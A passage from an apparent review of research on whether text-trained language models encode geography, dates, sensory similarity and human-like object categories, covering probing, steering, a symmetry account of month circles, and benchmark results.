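In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates. They gave each name to Llama-2, Meta's 2023 family of text-only models, and recorded the representation at the name's last token (a token is a word or part of one). They then trained linear probes on some of the names to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, from these representations, and tested the probes on the rest.

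They scored the probes with R², the share of variation a probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. The last two columns of the table show proximity error. For each name, this is the share of all predictions that land closer to the name's true position than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Names | Number | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Proximity error, 70B | Same, with the block held out |
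|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 (country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 (decade) |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 (year) |

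Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Scores for New York City were low, probably because people rarely write about most of its schools and bridges.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could get a high R² even if the model didn't represent where places are. If the model only had a separate yes-or-no marker for each country, the probe could learn each country's latitude and longitude from the training labels and place every city at the centre of the right country. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and checked where they placed that country's cities.

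When whole countries were left out, the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The missing countries were generally placed in the right direction from the average position of the other places, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space itself, because markers for larger regions, such as continents, could produce the same result. For dates, leaving out a whole century hardly changed the error.

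### How much was already in fixed word vectors?

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same probes on static word vectors of the kind fastText stores. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name explains about half the variation (R²) in coordinates and in year of death, compared with 88 and 78 per cent for Llama-2-7B. Part of the gap comes from ambiguous names, since two people called John Adams get the same averaged vector. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia entries, which avoid this problem, explained 79 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 80 per cent in year of death. On the same names, Llama-2-7B explained about 90 and 82 per cent.

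Much of the probes' accuracy comes from getting the country or century right. Guessing that each place is at its country's average position gives an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, a set of static vectors. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every set of predictions was worse than guessing the average.

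Another of Barenholtz's results indicates that Llama-2 encodes where places lie within a country, as well as which country they are in. After removing everything that a linear function could predict from country membership, Barenholtz trained new probes on what remained of the model's representations. These probes ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probes had missed some of this detail, presumably because differences between countries dominate a world map. Static vectors also carry a little of this within-country structure.

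Newer models' answers are similarly coarse. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, got the country right 97 per cent of the time and the city 23 per cent. Qwen3-235B, a text-only model from 2025, scored 87 and 3 per cent. Small random changes to the coordinates made little difference, so the models had probably not just memorised strings of digits.

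People also sort places by region. Louwerse and Zwaan mention a 1978 experiment in which participants misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, California. Reno is further west, although most of Nevada lies east of California. A model that relied on states and countries would make the same mistake, so its answers would match people's judgments better than they matched a map. None of the probing studies checked for this, because they compared models only with true coordinates.

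### Do models use these coordinates?

A probe can recover information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for individual neurons whose activity tracked place or date. They fixed one time neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. Switching off a space neuron worsened predictions most where the next word depended on location, such as a tropical climate code or the word "Europe".

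In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the representations of city names in GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. They edited each one in 80 small steps so that a probe would place the city either closer to its true position or further away, then had the model complete a sentence about which country the city was in. Moving cities away from their true positions cut accuracy by 50 percentage points, to almost zero. Moving them closer raised it by only 0.2 points.

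Chen and colleagues think the model was already using its spatial information about as well as it could. The collapse is harder to interpret, because eighty steps in one direction may leave a representation unlike anything the model normally computes, and the model might then fail at any question about the city. A companion experiment gives better evidence. In it, a separate classifier predicted the country from the model's last layer. Random changes had no effect, but moving Tokyo's representation towards that of Buenos Aires raised the scores of South American countries and lowered those of Asian ones, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats such interventions as a way to find out whether a model uses the match between its internal structure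 and the world.

The clearest result for dates comes from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026). An ordinary probe reads the date along one straight direction. Modell's probe also learns which other functions of the date can be read linearly, and uses them to reconstruct the whole curve along which the model arranges dates. In Llama-2-7B, this curve bends through several dimensions and roughly separates the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. By moving representations along the curve, Modell could influence the model to give a chosen release year for famous songs, films and books. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the curve than a drop in accuracy would be, because merely damaging the representations could lower accuracy but would not produce the intended year.

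Other experiments concern the positions of objects described in a prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), steering changed a model's answer as intended in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". If the answers depended only on a three-dimensional layout, steering should work about equally well in opposite directions, so something else, perhaps a bias toward certain words, must also affect them. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that removing the most important spatial features from Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, reduced accuracy on orientation problems by 29 per cent, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect.

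### Teaching a few directions and testing the rest

If a model has learned how a set of concepts is laid out but not how that layout is oriented, a few examples should be enough to supply the orientation. Similarly, a person who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. If they are wrongly told that east is north, they will conclude that west is south, which is wrong but consistent with what they were told.

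*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested five text-only models, GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, on directions and colours. Each direction was represented as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so that a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". The prompt contained labelled grids for some directions, such as north and east, and the model had to name others, such as south and west. For colours, the prompt gave about 60 names with their RGB values, mostly from one region of colour space, and the test used colours from elsewhere.

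Web pages contain many such grids and colour tables, so GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds. In a rotated world, "north" might mean the right-hand side of the grid, with every other direction turned by the same amount. Rotation keeps the relations among the words but makes memorised answers wrong. In the scrambled worlds, they assigned names to positions at random, which also destroys the relations. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3's first answer for concepts that were missing from the prompt.

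| | True world | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing among the words in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms (left, top and so on) | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

Rotation made almost no difference and scrambling made a large one, as one would expect if GPT-3 was using the relations among the words. The GPT-2 models stayed near chance on directions. GPT-3 was still wrong on most first attempts, although one of its three best answers was right about 60 per cent of the time for compass directions. (The paper's text gives over 40 per cent for first answers on colours, but its table gives 23.)

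The colour result is weaker evidence than the compass result that GPT-3 had learned how the words relate, because of how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if it matched any part of the true name, so "blue" was right for "navy blue", and "blue" was always in the prompt. A model could therefore get answers right by copying the name of the closest labelled colour. Copying would work equally well after rotation, which preserves distances, but would fail after scrambling. It would not produce "south" when the prompt shows only north and east.

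### Why the months form a circle

Inside language models, the months form a circle and historical years form a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain both with a single property of text. Let *Pᵢ* be the frequency of word *i* and *Pᵢⱼ* the frequency with which words *i* and *j* appear close together. Their association score is

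$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

The score is zero when the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they appear together more often. Earlier work had shown that simple word-embedding models, such as word2vec, learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales it. The leading eigenvectors are those with the largest eigenvalues, and they account for most of the matrix.

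Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on the gap between them, so that January goes with March exactly as May goes with July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Six alternate months are enough to show what follows. These scores are invented:

| Gap | Appearances together, relative to chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same month | 2.33 | 0.8 |
| Two months | 1.35 | 0.3 |
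| Four months | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| Six months | 0.54 | −0.6 |

With the months in the order January, March, May, July, September, November, the matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3&-0.4&-0.6&-0.4&0.3\\0.3&0.8&0.3&-0.4&-0.6&-0.4\\-0.4&0.3&0.8&0.3&-0.4&-0.6\\-0.6&-0.4&0.3&0.8&0.3&-0.4\\-0.4&-0.6&-0.4&0.3&0.8&0.3\\0.3&-0.4&-0.6&-0.4&0.3&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Such a matrix is circulant, and waves are always among its eigenvectors. Take a cosine wave that completes one cycle in the year: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. Multiplying the January row by it gives

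$$0.8+0.15+0.2+0.6+0.2+0.15=2.1$$

which is 2.1 times the wave's January value. The March row gives 1.05, which is 2.1 times 0.5, and the other rows work the same way. The matching sine wave (0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87) also has the eigenvalue 2.1. Waves with two cycles a year have the eigenvalue 0.3, and the remaining two eigenvalues are zero.

The word-embedding model uses these waves as coordinates, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. In the two leading dimensions, January is at (0.84, 0), March at (0.42, 0.72), May at (−0.42, 0.72), July at (−0.84, 0), September at (−0.42, −0.72) and November at (0.42, −0.72). The six months form a circle in calendar order, each 0.84 from the centre and 60 degrees from the next. The faster waves add a smaller loop, with a radius of 0.32, in two further dimensions.

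Symmetry alone guarantees waves but not the right order. If writers mostly mentioned January alongside July, the two-cycle waves could have the largest eigenvalue, and January and July would share the same point. The months appear in calendar order because their association falls steadily as the gap between them grows, which gives the slowest wave the largest eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits the real co-occurrences of months and years well.

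### From months to years and maps

Years do not wrap round, so their matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues could still derive the eigenvectors exactly by assuming that association declines exponentially with the gap between years. These eigenvectors are again waves, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles, and the years form an open, rippled curve instead of a loop. For places, the proof covers points on an even grid that wraps round at its edges. The American states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers assumed that association depends only on the distance between the states' centres and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and the patterns inside word embeddings and a language model looked similar.

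A linear probe can recover a date or latitude from a curved arrangement because it can add sine waves of increasing frequency, and each added wave brings the sum closer to a straight line. The theory bounds the squared error by an amount that shrinks roughly as *r*^(−1/*D*), where *r* is the number of components the probe may use and *D* is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline (*D* = 1) and four times as many for a map (*D* = 2).

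It may also explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on held-out continents. A sum of waves fitted to a straight line over one range will usually bend away from it outside that range. A probe trained without the Americas could therefore misplace them badly even if the model had a good arrangement of the whole world, so the failure is weak evidence against an internal map.

Text can carry this structure without stating distances explicitly. Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between two months from the word-association matrix for English Wikipedia, and the word embeddings still put the months in a circle. The months get their order from seasonal words. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.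 Barenholtz found similar clues to location. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of southern places were closer to "dengue". In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a nonlinear probe could read overall coordinates from a language model trained on descriptions of how nearby places relate, which suggests that a map can be assembled from local information.

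Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word-embedding models, which learn from pairs of words. They showed that the predicted shapes also appear in large language models, but not that training must produce them. Language models also use context, which the theory leaves out. For example, "May" is both a month and a common verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the circle formed by the months becomes more regular from layer to layer.

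### What text leaves out

On this account, text preserves the structure of a domain when word usage reflects distances within that domain. Writers have many reasons to mention neighbouring places or adjacent months together, and these joint mentions accumulate over billions of sentences. When usage depends on something else, the structure should be distorted. In Louwerse and Zwaan's data, "New York" and "New Orleans" had a cosine of 0.88, far higher than geography would suggest, apparently because both contain "New".

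Colour is a harder case for the same reason. English speakers often mention red and green together when writing about traffic lights and Christmas, although the colours are far apart on the colour wheel. They also seldom distinguish two slightly different greens in writing, and if they use one name for both, a model can't learn the difference from that name. This could be why colour words agreed so weakly with perception, while hex codes, which do distinguish the two greens, gave a clear circle.

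Researchers can test this explanation without a language model by plotting how often pairs of colour names appear together against how different the colours look, as Karkada and colleagues did with months and the gaps between them. If the names do not appear together steadily less often as the colours look more different, the theory gives no reason to expect a colour circle from those pairs alone. Any circle would then have to come from associations with other words.

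## Do text-only models recover sound, taste, smell and bodily experience?

Writers often mention months and cities, but they have few words specific to sound. Siedenburg and Saitis (2023), in *The language of sounds unheard*, point out that most adjectives for sound, such as "bright", "rough" and "high", come from other kinds of experience. If a model can learn a domain's structure from text only when word usage reflects that structure, sounds, tastes and smells should be harder for a text-only model than dates. But a model can also learn from published measurements of human hearing.

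### Six kinds of sensation, one prompt

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar two sensations are. Each prompt contained a sentence about the data, a question with a scale from 0 to 1, three example pairs with human ratings, and a new pair with the rating left blank. The full prompts are in the preprint (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). The colour examples, given as hex codes, were two oranges (0.76), a yellow-green and a green (0.45), and red and sky blue (0.02). The examples stayed the same for every pair in a dataset. Each model rated each pair ten times, and the researchers correlated the averages with the human data.

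| | Items | What the model received | Human data | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 notes over two octaves | Frequency in hertz | New ratings, 55 people | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones, 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | Decibels | Confusions | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 spectral colours | Hex code | Older ratings | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | Phonetic symbol | New ratings, 64 people | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
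| Taste | 10 flavours | Name | Confusions | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Name | Ratings from five studies | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

(The preprint gave 0.89 for colour.) For loudness and taste, the human data record how often people mistook one item for another. If *p*ₓᵧ is the share of trials on which people took *x* for *y*, the similarity is

$$s_{xy}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{xy}\,p_{yx}}{p_{xx}\,p_{yy}}}$$

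If people identify two flavours correctly 80 per cent of the time and mistake them for each other the other 20 per cent, the flavours have a similarity of 0.25.

The models received numbers for the three domains with high scores, and symbols or names for the three with moderate scores. Numbers can make the task very easy. In the loudness prompt, the human similarities were 1 for two identical tones, 0.51 for tones 1 decibel apart and 0.35 for tones 1.5 decibels apart. A rule that halves the similarity with every decibel gives 1, 0.50 and 0.35. A model could apply this rule to the other pairs by subtracting their decibel levels, without knowing anything about how people hear loudness.

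The flavours' names can also hint at which ones taste similar. They included "salt-sugar", "acid-sugar" and "quinine-sugar", which share a word as well as an ingredient. With only ten flavours, a few such pairs can change the correlation noticeably.

Marjieh and colleagues could estimate the human reliability ceiling for the two datasets they had collected themselves. In the preprint, it was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 seemed to predict people's judgments better than other people did. The published figures are 0.95 and 0.63. These increases match the Spearman-Brown correction, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which estimates the reliability of the whole group from the agreement *r* between its halves. GPT-4 therefore falls slightly below the human figure in both cases, though for consonants the difference is within the margin of error. A model that reproduced the true average judgments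 could exceed the human figure. It would score about 0.79 on consonants, the square root of 0.63, because only the human side of the comparison would contain noise.

### Octaves and textbooks

Musicians measure the distance between notes in semitones. A note with a frequency of *f* hertz has the pitch

$$p = 12\log_2\!\left(\frac{f}{440}\right)+69$$

so doubling the frequency raises it by 12 semitones, or one octave. Western listeners find notes an octave apart especially alike. Their similarity ratings fall as two notes move apart but jump up again at 12 semitones, and the models' ratings did the same. The notes in the three example pairs were 4, 9 and 15 semitones apart, so the models did not learn about octaves from the prompt.

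Multidimensional scaling of GPT-3's ratings gave a spiral with one turn per octave, so each note sits directly above the same note an octave lower. The researchers had first averaged all pairs with the same interval, which made similarity depend only on the interval. The same symmetry puts the months in a circle. With that symmetry, a jump in similarity at 12 semitones is enough to produce a spiral. The jump is therefore the main finding, and the smoothness of the spiral adds little to it.

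The models could not have memorised the human ratings for pitch, which were new, but they could have read about the pattern in them. Roger Shepard published a paper on the geometry of musical pitch in 1982, and any introduction to music theory explains octaves. Marjieh and colleagues tested whether the models relied on standard tables of notes by shifting the notes randomly by a tenth of a semitone, so that their frequencies no longer appeared in those tables. GPT-4's correlation rose slightly, to 0.95. This rules out simple lookup, but a model could still compute the ratio of two frequencies and apply what it has read about octaves. GPT-4 mentioned the octave when explaining 10 of the 13 comparisons with a ratio of two to one, although a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

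Phonetics may play the same role for consonants. Textbooks classify consonants by where and how the mouth blocks the air and whether the vocal cords vibrate. GPT-4 used the word "articulation" in 78 per cent of its explanations, "manner" in 61 per cent and "fricative" in 51 per cent. Its map also grouped the consonants by where in the mouth speakers form them.

A formula could show how much of this is textbook knowledge, as CIELAB did for colour in Kawakita's study. A formula for pitch could combine distance in semitones with a bonus for octaves, and one for consonants could count shared features. If these formulas matched people's judgments as well as GPT-4 does, the scores would show that the model can apply written theory to new cases, but would reveal little about what ordinary talk about music and voices conveys.

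### Colours without codes, and in Russian

Marjieh and colleagues did run such a check for colour. When they replaced each hex code with the nearest name from a list, such as "electric ultramarine" or "vivid gamboge", GPT-4's correlation with people's judgements fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, so it did not need arithmetic on the codes to do well. When they instead used words that 17 people had associated with the colours, the correlation was 0.53.

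This looks much better than the weak agreement for colour words in small open models, but the two tests are quite different. The 14 colours were pure spectral ones, which differ mainly in hue. GPT-4 was also shown three examples before giving ratings, whereas the studies of small models compared internal vectors. GPT-4's training on images may have helped too, although its lead over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch.

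In a second experiment, 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the GPT models chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colour chips. The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to compare the resulting groupings. The index measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of chips share a name, and it is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 in both, and data from an earlier laboratory study of English speakers scored about 0.74.

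Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 used both when prompted in Russian. It called 18 color chips *siniy* and 33 *goluboy*, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. Text-only GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction. In English, GPT-4 called 46 chips turquoise, compared with 15 for people.

The preprint presented the difference between languages as support for the idea that language reshapes perception. The published version adds that the two languages may simply divide the same perceptual space differently. That explanation seems sufficient, since the task was to choose names. GPT-4 also named colours less well from CIELAB coordinates than from the more familiar hex codes.

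### Instruments and everyday sounds

Siedenburg and Saitis also question the high scores because GPT-3 might have seen the loudness data, published in 1978, and the timbre data, published in 2018, during training. For their own experiment, they used ratings by 540 people that appeared in early 2023, after the model's training data ended. They asked ChatGPT to rate eight orchestral instruments, each in a low, middle and high register, on 20 scales such as "nasal, buzzy, pinched".

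In Siedenburg and Saitis's study, ChatGPT's average ratings of instrument timbre correlated positively with people's on 12 of the 20 scales. Agreement was strongest for "deep, thick, heavy" (0.86) and "sparkling, brilliant, bright" (0.81). But in a factor analysis, ChatGPT's arrangement of the scales relative to each other matched the human one no better than chance. A model can thus rate a low tuba note as heavy, as people do, without reproducing the human geometry of timbre. ChatGPT had to give all 60 ratings for an instrument in one reply, which may have lowered their quality, and the model dates from February 2023.

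*AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on sounds identified only in words. One task was to choose which of two instrument sounds has the higher pitch. Always giving the more common answer would be right 52 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters also scored 52 per cent, and Qwen3-30B, a text-only model from 2025, scored 57. On loudness and duration, Qwen3-30B did slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. It did much better at matching words such as "meow" to animals, choosing correctly from four options 72 per cent of the time, presumably because people write those words down.

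The contrast with the pitch score of 0.92 resembles that between colour words and hex codes. Model size could explain part of the difference, since GPT-4 is far larger than these models. The reference answers for loudness also came from the peak levels of recordings, which depend on microphone distance. Without human scores, it is unclear how well people would do from names alone.

Some of the missing knowledge may be present but hard to elicit. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on pitch from 42 to 75 per cent, though the training examples included none of the tested sounds. Text-only models with more knowledge of sound also tend to understand audio better once developers adapt them to receive it, according to *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026).

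### Smell

Marjieh's six datasets did not include smell, which has no simple physical scale like frequency. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, wrote 1,010 questions in eight categories and tested 21 model configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 64.4 per cent. That average covers tasks of very different difficulty:

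| Task | Best score of any model |
|---|---|
| Does this molecule smell at all? | 92.0% |
| Main descriptor, from four options | 80.0% |
| Which food or drink has these molecules, from four options | 80.0% |
| More pleasant of two molecules | 74.9% |
| More intense of two molecules | 74.9% |
| Which smell receptors a molecule activates | 52.8% |
| All fitting descriptors, from 138 | 42.2% |
| How similar two mixtures smell, from four levels | 35.0% |

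Makri and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the names of the molecules and once with SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a string of characters. Every configuration did better with names, by 7 percentage points on average. They conclude that models mainly retrieve what people have written about a named substance instead of working out its smell from its structure. The evidence for this is strong for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 52.7 per cent with names and 33.8 per cent, barely above chance, with SMILES. It is weaker for the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 2.4 points lower with SMILES, either because it can reason about structures or because it recognises the molecule and recalls its name. Testing models on molecules that nobody has written about would help to distinguish these explanations.

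The mixture task comes closest to testing concept geometry, and the models did worst on it. They treated mixtures as similar when the mixtures shared molecules, but people can find that two mixtures smell alike even when they have no molecules in common. For pairs that smell similar, the models were correct about 85 per cent of the time when the mixtures shared many molecules, and almost never when they shared few.

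Models also only roughly reproduce the human geometry of single odours. In *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the similarity of all 12,720 pairs of 160 odour names. They compared the ratings with a 1985 dataset in which panellists had scored each odour on 146 descriptors. The correlation was 0.33 when human distances were measured by cosine, but there was no meaningful relation when they were measured by ordinary straight-line distance. Larger models did better than smaller ones, so 0.33 is unlikely to be the limit for text.

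### How strongly a word evokes a sense

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared existing human ratings of 4,442 ordinary words on 18 scales with ratings from four models. Seven scales covered properties not directly about the body, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. Six measured how much people experience the concept through a given sense, including interoception (the sense of the body's internal state), and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a given body part. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which Xu's group classed as text-only, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also been trained on images. Early prompts produced replies that the model had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each concept.

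For each scale and model, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. Models passed, meaning there was no evidence of a shortfall, in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-bodily scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six passes on the sensory and motor scales, while the text-only models had none in 22 comparisons. A model that reports the average opinion will often agree with a person better than another person does, so the test is lenient and a failure is more informative than a pass.

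GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings for words correlated with average human ratings at 0.90, but its ratings for actions with the feet and legs correlated at only 0.38 in the preprint by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*. Xu and colleagues suggest that writers describe movements less often than other properties, or that knowing an action depends more on performing it. Their results do not show that the gap is a fixed limit of learning from text. They later tested DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model released in December 2024, and it performed about as well as GPT-4.

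The sensory gap also depends on the measure. When Xu and colleagues used RSA to compare distances between words, the two GPT models' agreement with people was only 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-bodily ones, but 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For PaLM and Gemini, agreement was more than 0.2 lower on both the sensory and motor scales.

### Distances within a sense and the strength of a sense

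Language models seem to know a great deal about the senses in Marjieh's results and much less in Xu's, but the two studies measured different things, so a model could do well on one task and badly on the other. A scale for the strength of taste puts lemon and honey close together because both evoke taste strongly, although one is sour and the other sweet. Marjieh's taste data would separate them, but would not show whether a word such as "party" brings taste to mind at all.

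Marjieh's and Xu's results are also closer than they first appear. Marjieh's models scored highest when given frequencies, decibels and hex codes, which Xu's models never received. Marjieh's models had moderate scores when given only the names of flavours and instruments, and many of Xu's sensory scores were moderate too. Marjieh's prompts also included three human ratings to show how people used the scale.

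Low correlations for taste and smell are partly due to the human ratings. Most words have little to do with either sense, so their ratings cluster near zero and small disagreements change their order. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT models with people on 3,611 words, using agreement between people as the benchmark. It measured that agreement by repeatedly splitting the human raters into two random groups of ten and correlating the groups' ratings. A model's taste score should be compared with this kind of human agreement, not with the 0.90 for pleasantness.

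Lack of training on the rating scale may explain another part of the gap. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, whose distances between words on the sensory and motor scales correlated with people's at 0.19. After fine-tuning on human ratings of English words, the correlation on the English test set was 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised the English correlation to 0.58. The Dutch data covered only the senses, yet agreement on the motor scales also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

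The training consisted of words and numbers, with no sounds, flavours or movements, so the model must have extended the ratings to new words through relations it had already learned. But the ratings came from people with bodies, and they gave the model information that its original training had not made usable. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far language and sensory experience can be separated if language already carries so much sensory information. Wu's experiment makes them even harder to separate, because written ratings of 2,358 English words closed much of a gap that looked like a lack of experience.

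## Do models group everyday objects the way people do?

People group lemons with limes partly because both are fruit and both go into drinks. Writers often mention what kind of thing an object is and what it is used for, so a text-only model might group everyday objects much as people do, even if it represents little about how they look, taste or smell.

Most tests of whether models group objects the way people do use the odd-one-out choices in THINGS, a dataset of 1,854 photographed objects. Its 4.7 million choices cover less than half a per cent of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects, so researchers fit vectors to those choices and use the vectors to predict the rest. For people, the fit yields 66 dimensions, with labels such as "animal-related", "red" and "tubular".

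### Sixty-six dimensions for two models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models the same 4.7 million questions. GPT-3.5, which is text-only, received each object's name and a short definition. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early vision-language model from Google, received the photographs. The researchers fitted vectors to each model's choices with the method they used for people, repeated the fit from different random starts, and dropped dimensions that largely duplicated others. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human number, so the equal count is not evidence that the models resemble people.

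| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the fitted vectors predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible score on those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that are easy to name, of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed to explain nearly all choices about an object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

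The first two rows compare each system with itself, so they show that the models chose in an orderly way, but not that they chose as people do. The dimensions' names are also only modest evidence, since people are good at finding a theme in a handful of pictures. They are still some evidence, because Du's group could not name any of the dimensions it fitted to random vectors.

The fourth row compares models with people. Its threshold, a correlation of 0.4, is generous, because two dimensions correlated at that level share only 16 per cent of their variation. By that standard, just under half of GPT-3.5's dimensions and almost two thirds of Gemini's have a human counterpart.

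The mismatches involve colour, shape and how finely categories are split. People had dimensions for white, red and black, and for tubular and rounded shapes. GPT-3.5 had none of these, but it split categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for fruit and vegetables, for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. In one set of three objects, people paired two because both were red, while the model relied on whether objects were protective. Gemini had some dimensions for shape and for crowded scenes, but none for particular colours, although it was given the photographs.

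GPT-3.5 lacked colour dimensions partly because it was given dictionary definitions. A definition of a cup does not give the colour of the cup in the photograph, and Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the particular image brought a language model closer to people. The two models also came from different companies and differed in much besides their access to pictures, so the gap between 31 and 42 does not measure what images add.

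### Concepts from definitions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* examined the internal representations of Llama 3 70B, a text-only model from 2024 trained only to predict the next token. A word such as "bat" is ambiguous, so the researchers gave the model definitions instead. Each prompt contained one or more example definitions, each followed by the word it defined, and then a new definition with the word missing. The researchers recorded the model's vector for the new definition just before it produced the word. The model produced exactly the right word 80 per cent of the time with one example and 89 per cent with 24.

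The Llama 3 vectors predicted 52.4 per cent of people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS, which is 56 per cent of the way from guessing to the human reliability ceiling. FastText got 30 per cent of the way, and a method with a separate vector for each dictionary sense of a word got 48 per cent. So a much simpler method that distinguishes word senses achieved most of Llama 3's improvement over guessing.

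The vectors did better at ordering objects along a named scale. The researchers used them to predict human ratings for 52 pairings of a category with a feature, such as animals by speed, and the median correlation was 0.82. A model can therefore contain detailed knowledge about the members of a category that can't be seen in the overall distances between them.

Models also look more human when people judge words instead of photographs. *Cat, Rat, Meow* used 2,539 questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The average person agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time. Several models' representations matched that rate at their best layer, including those of a model with only 450 million parameters. A model that always chose the majority answer would score 100 per cent, so 82 per cent is not a ceiling. The models also missed some obvious associations. Most people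 matched "cat" with "meow" rather than "rat", but every model without instruction tuning chose "rat".

### Which training choices matter?

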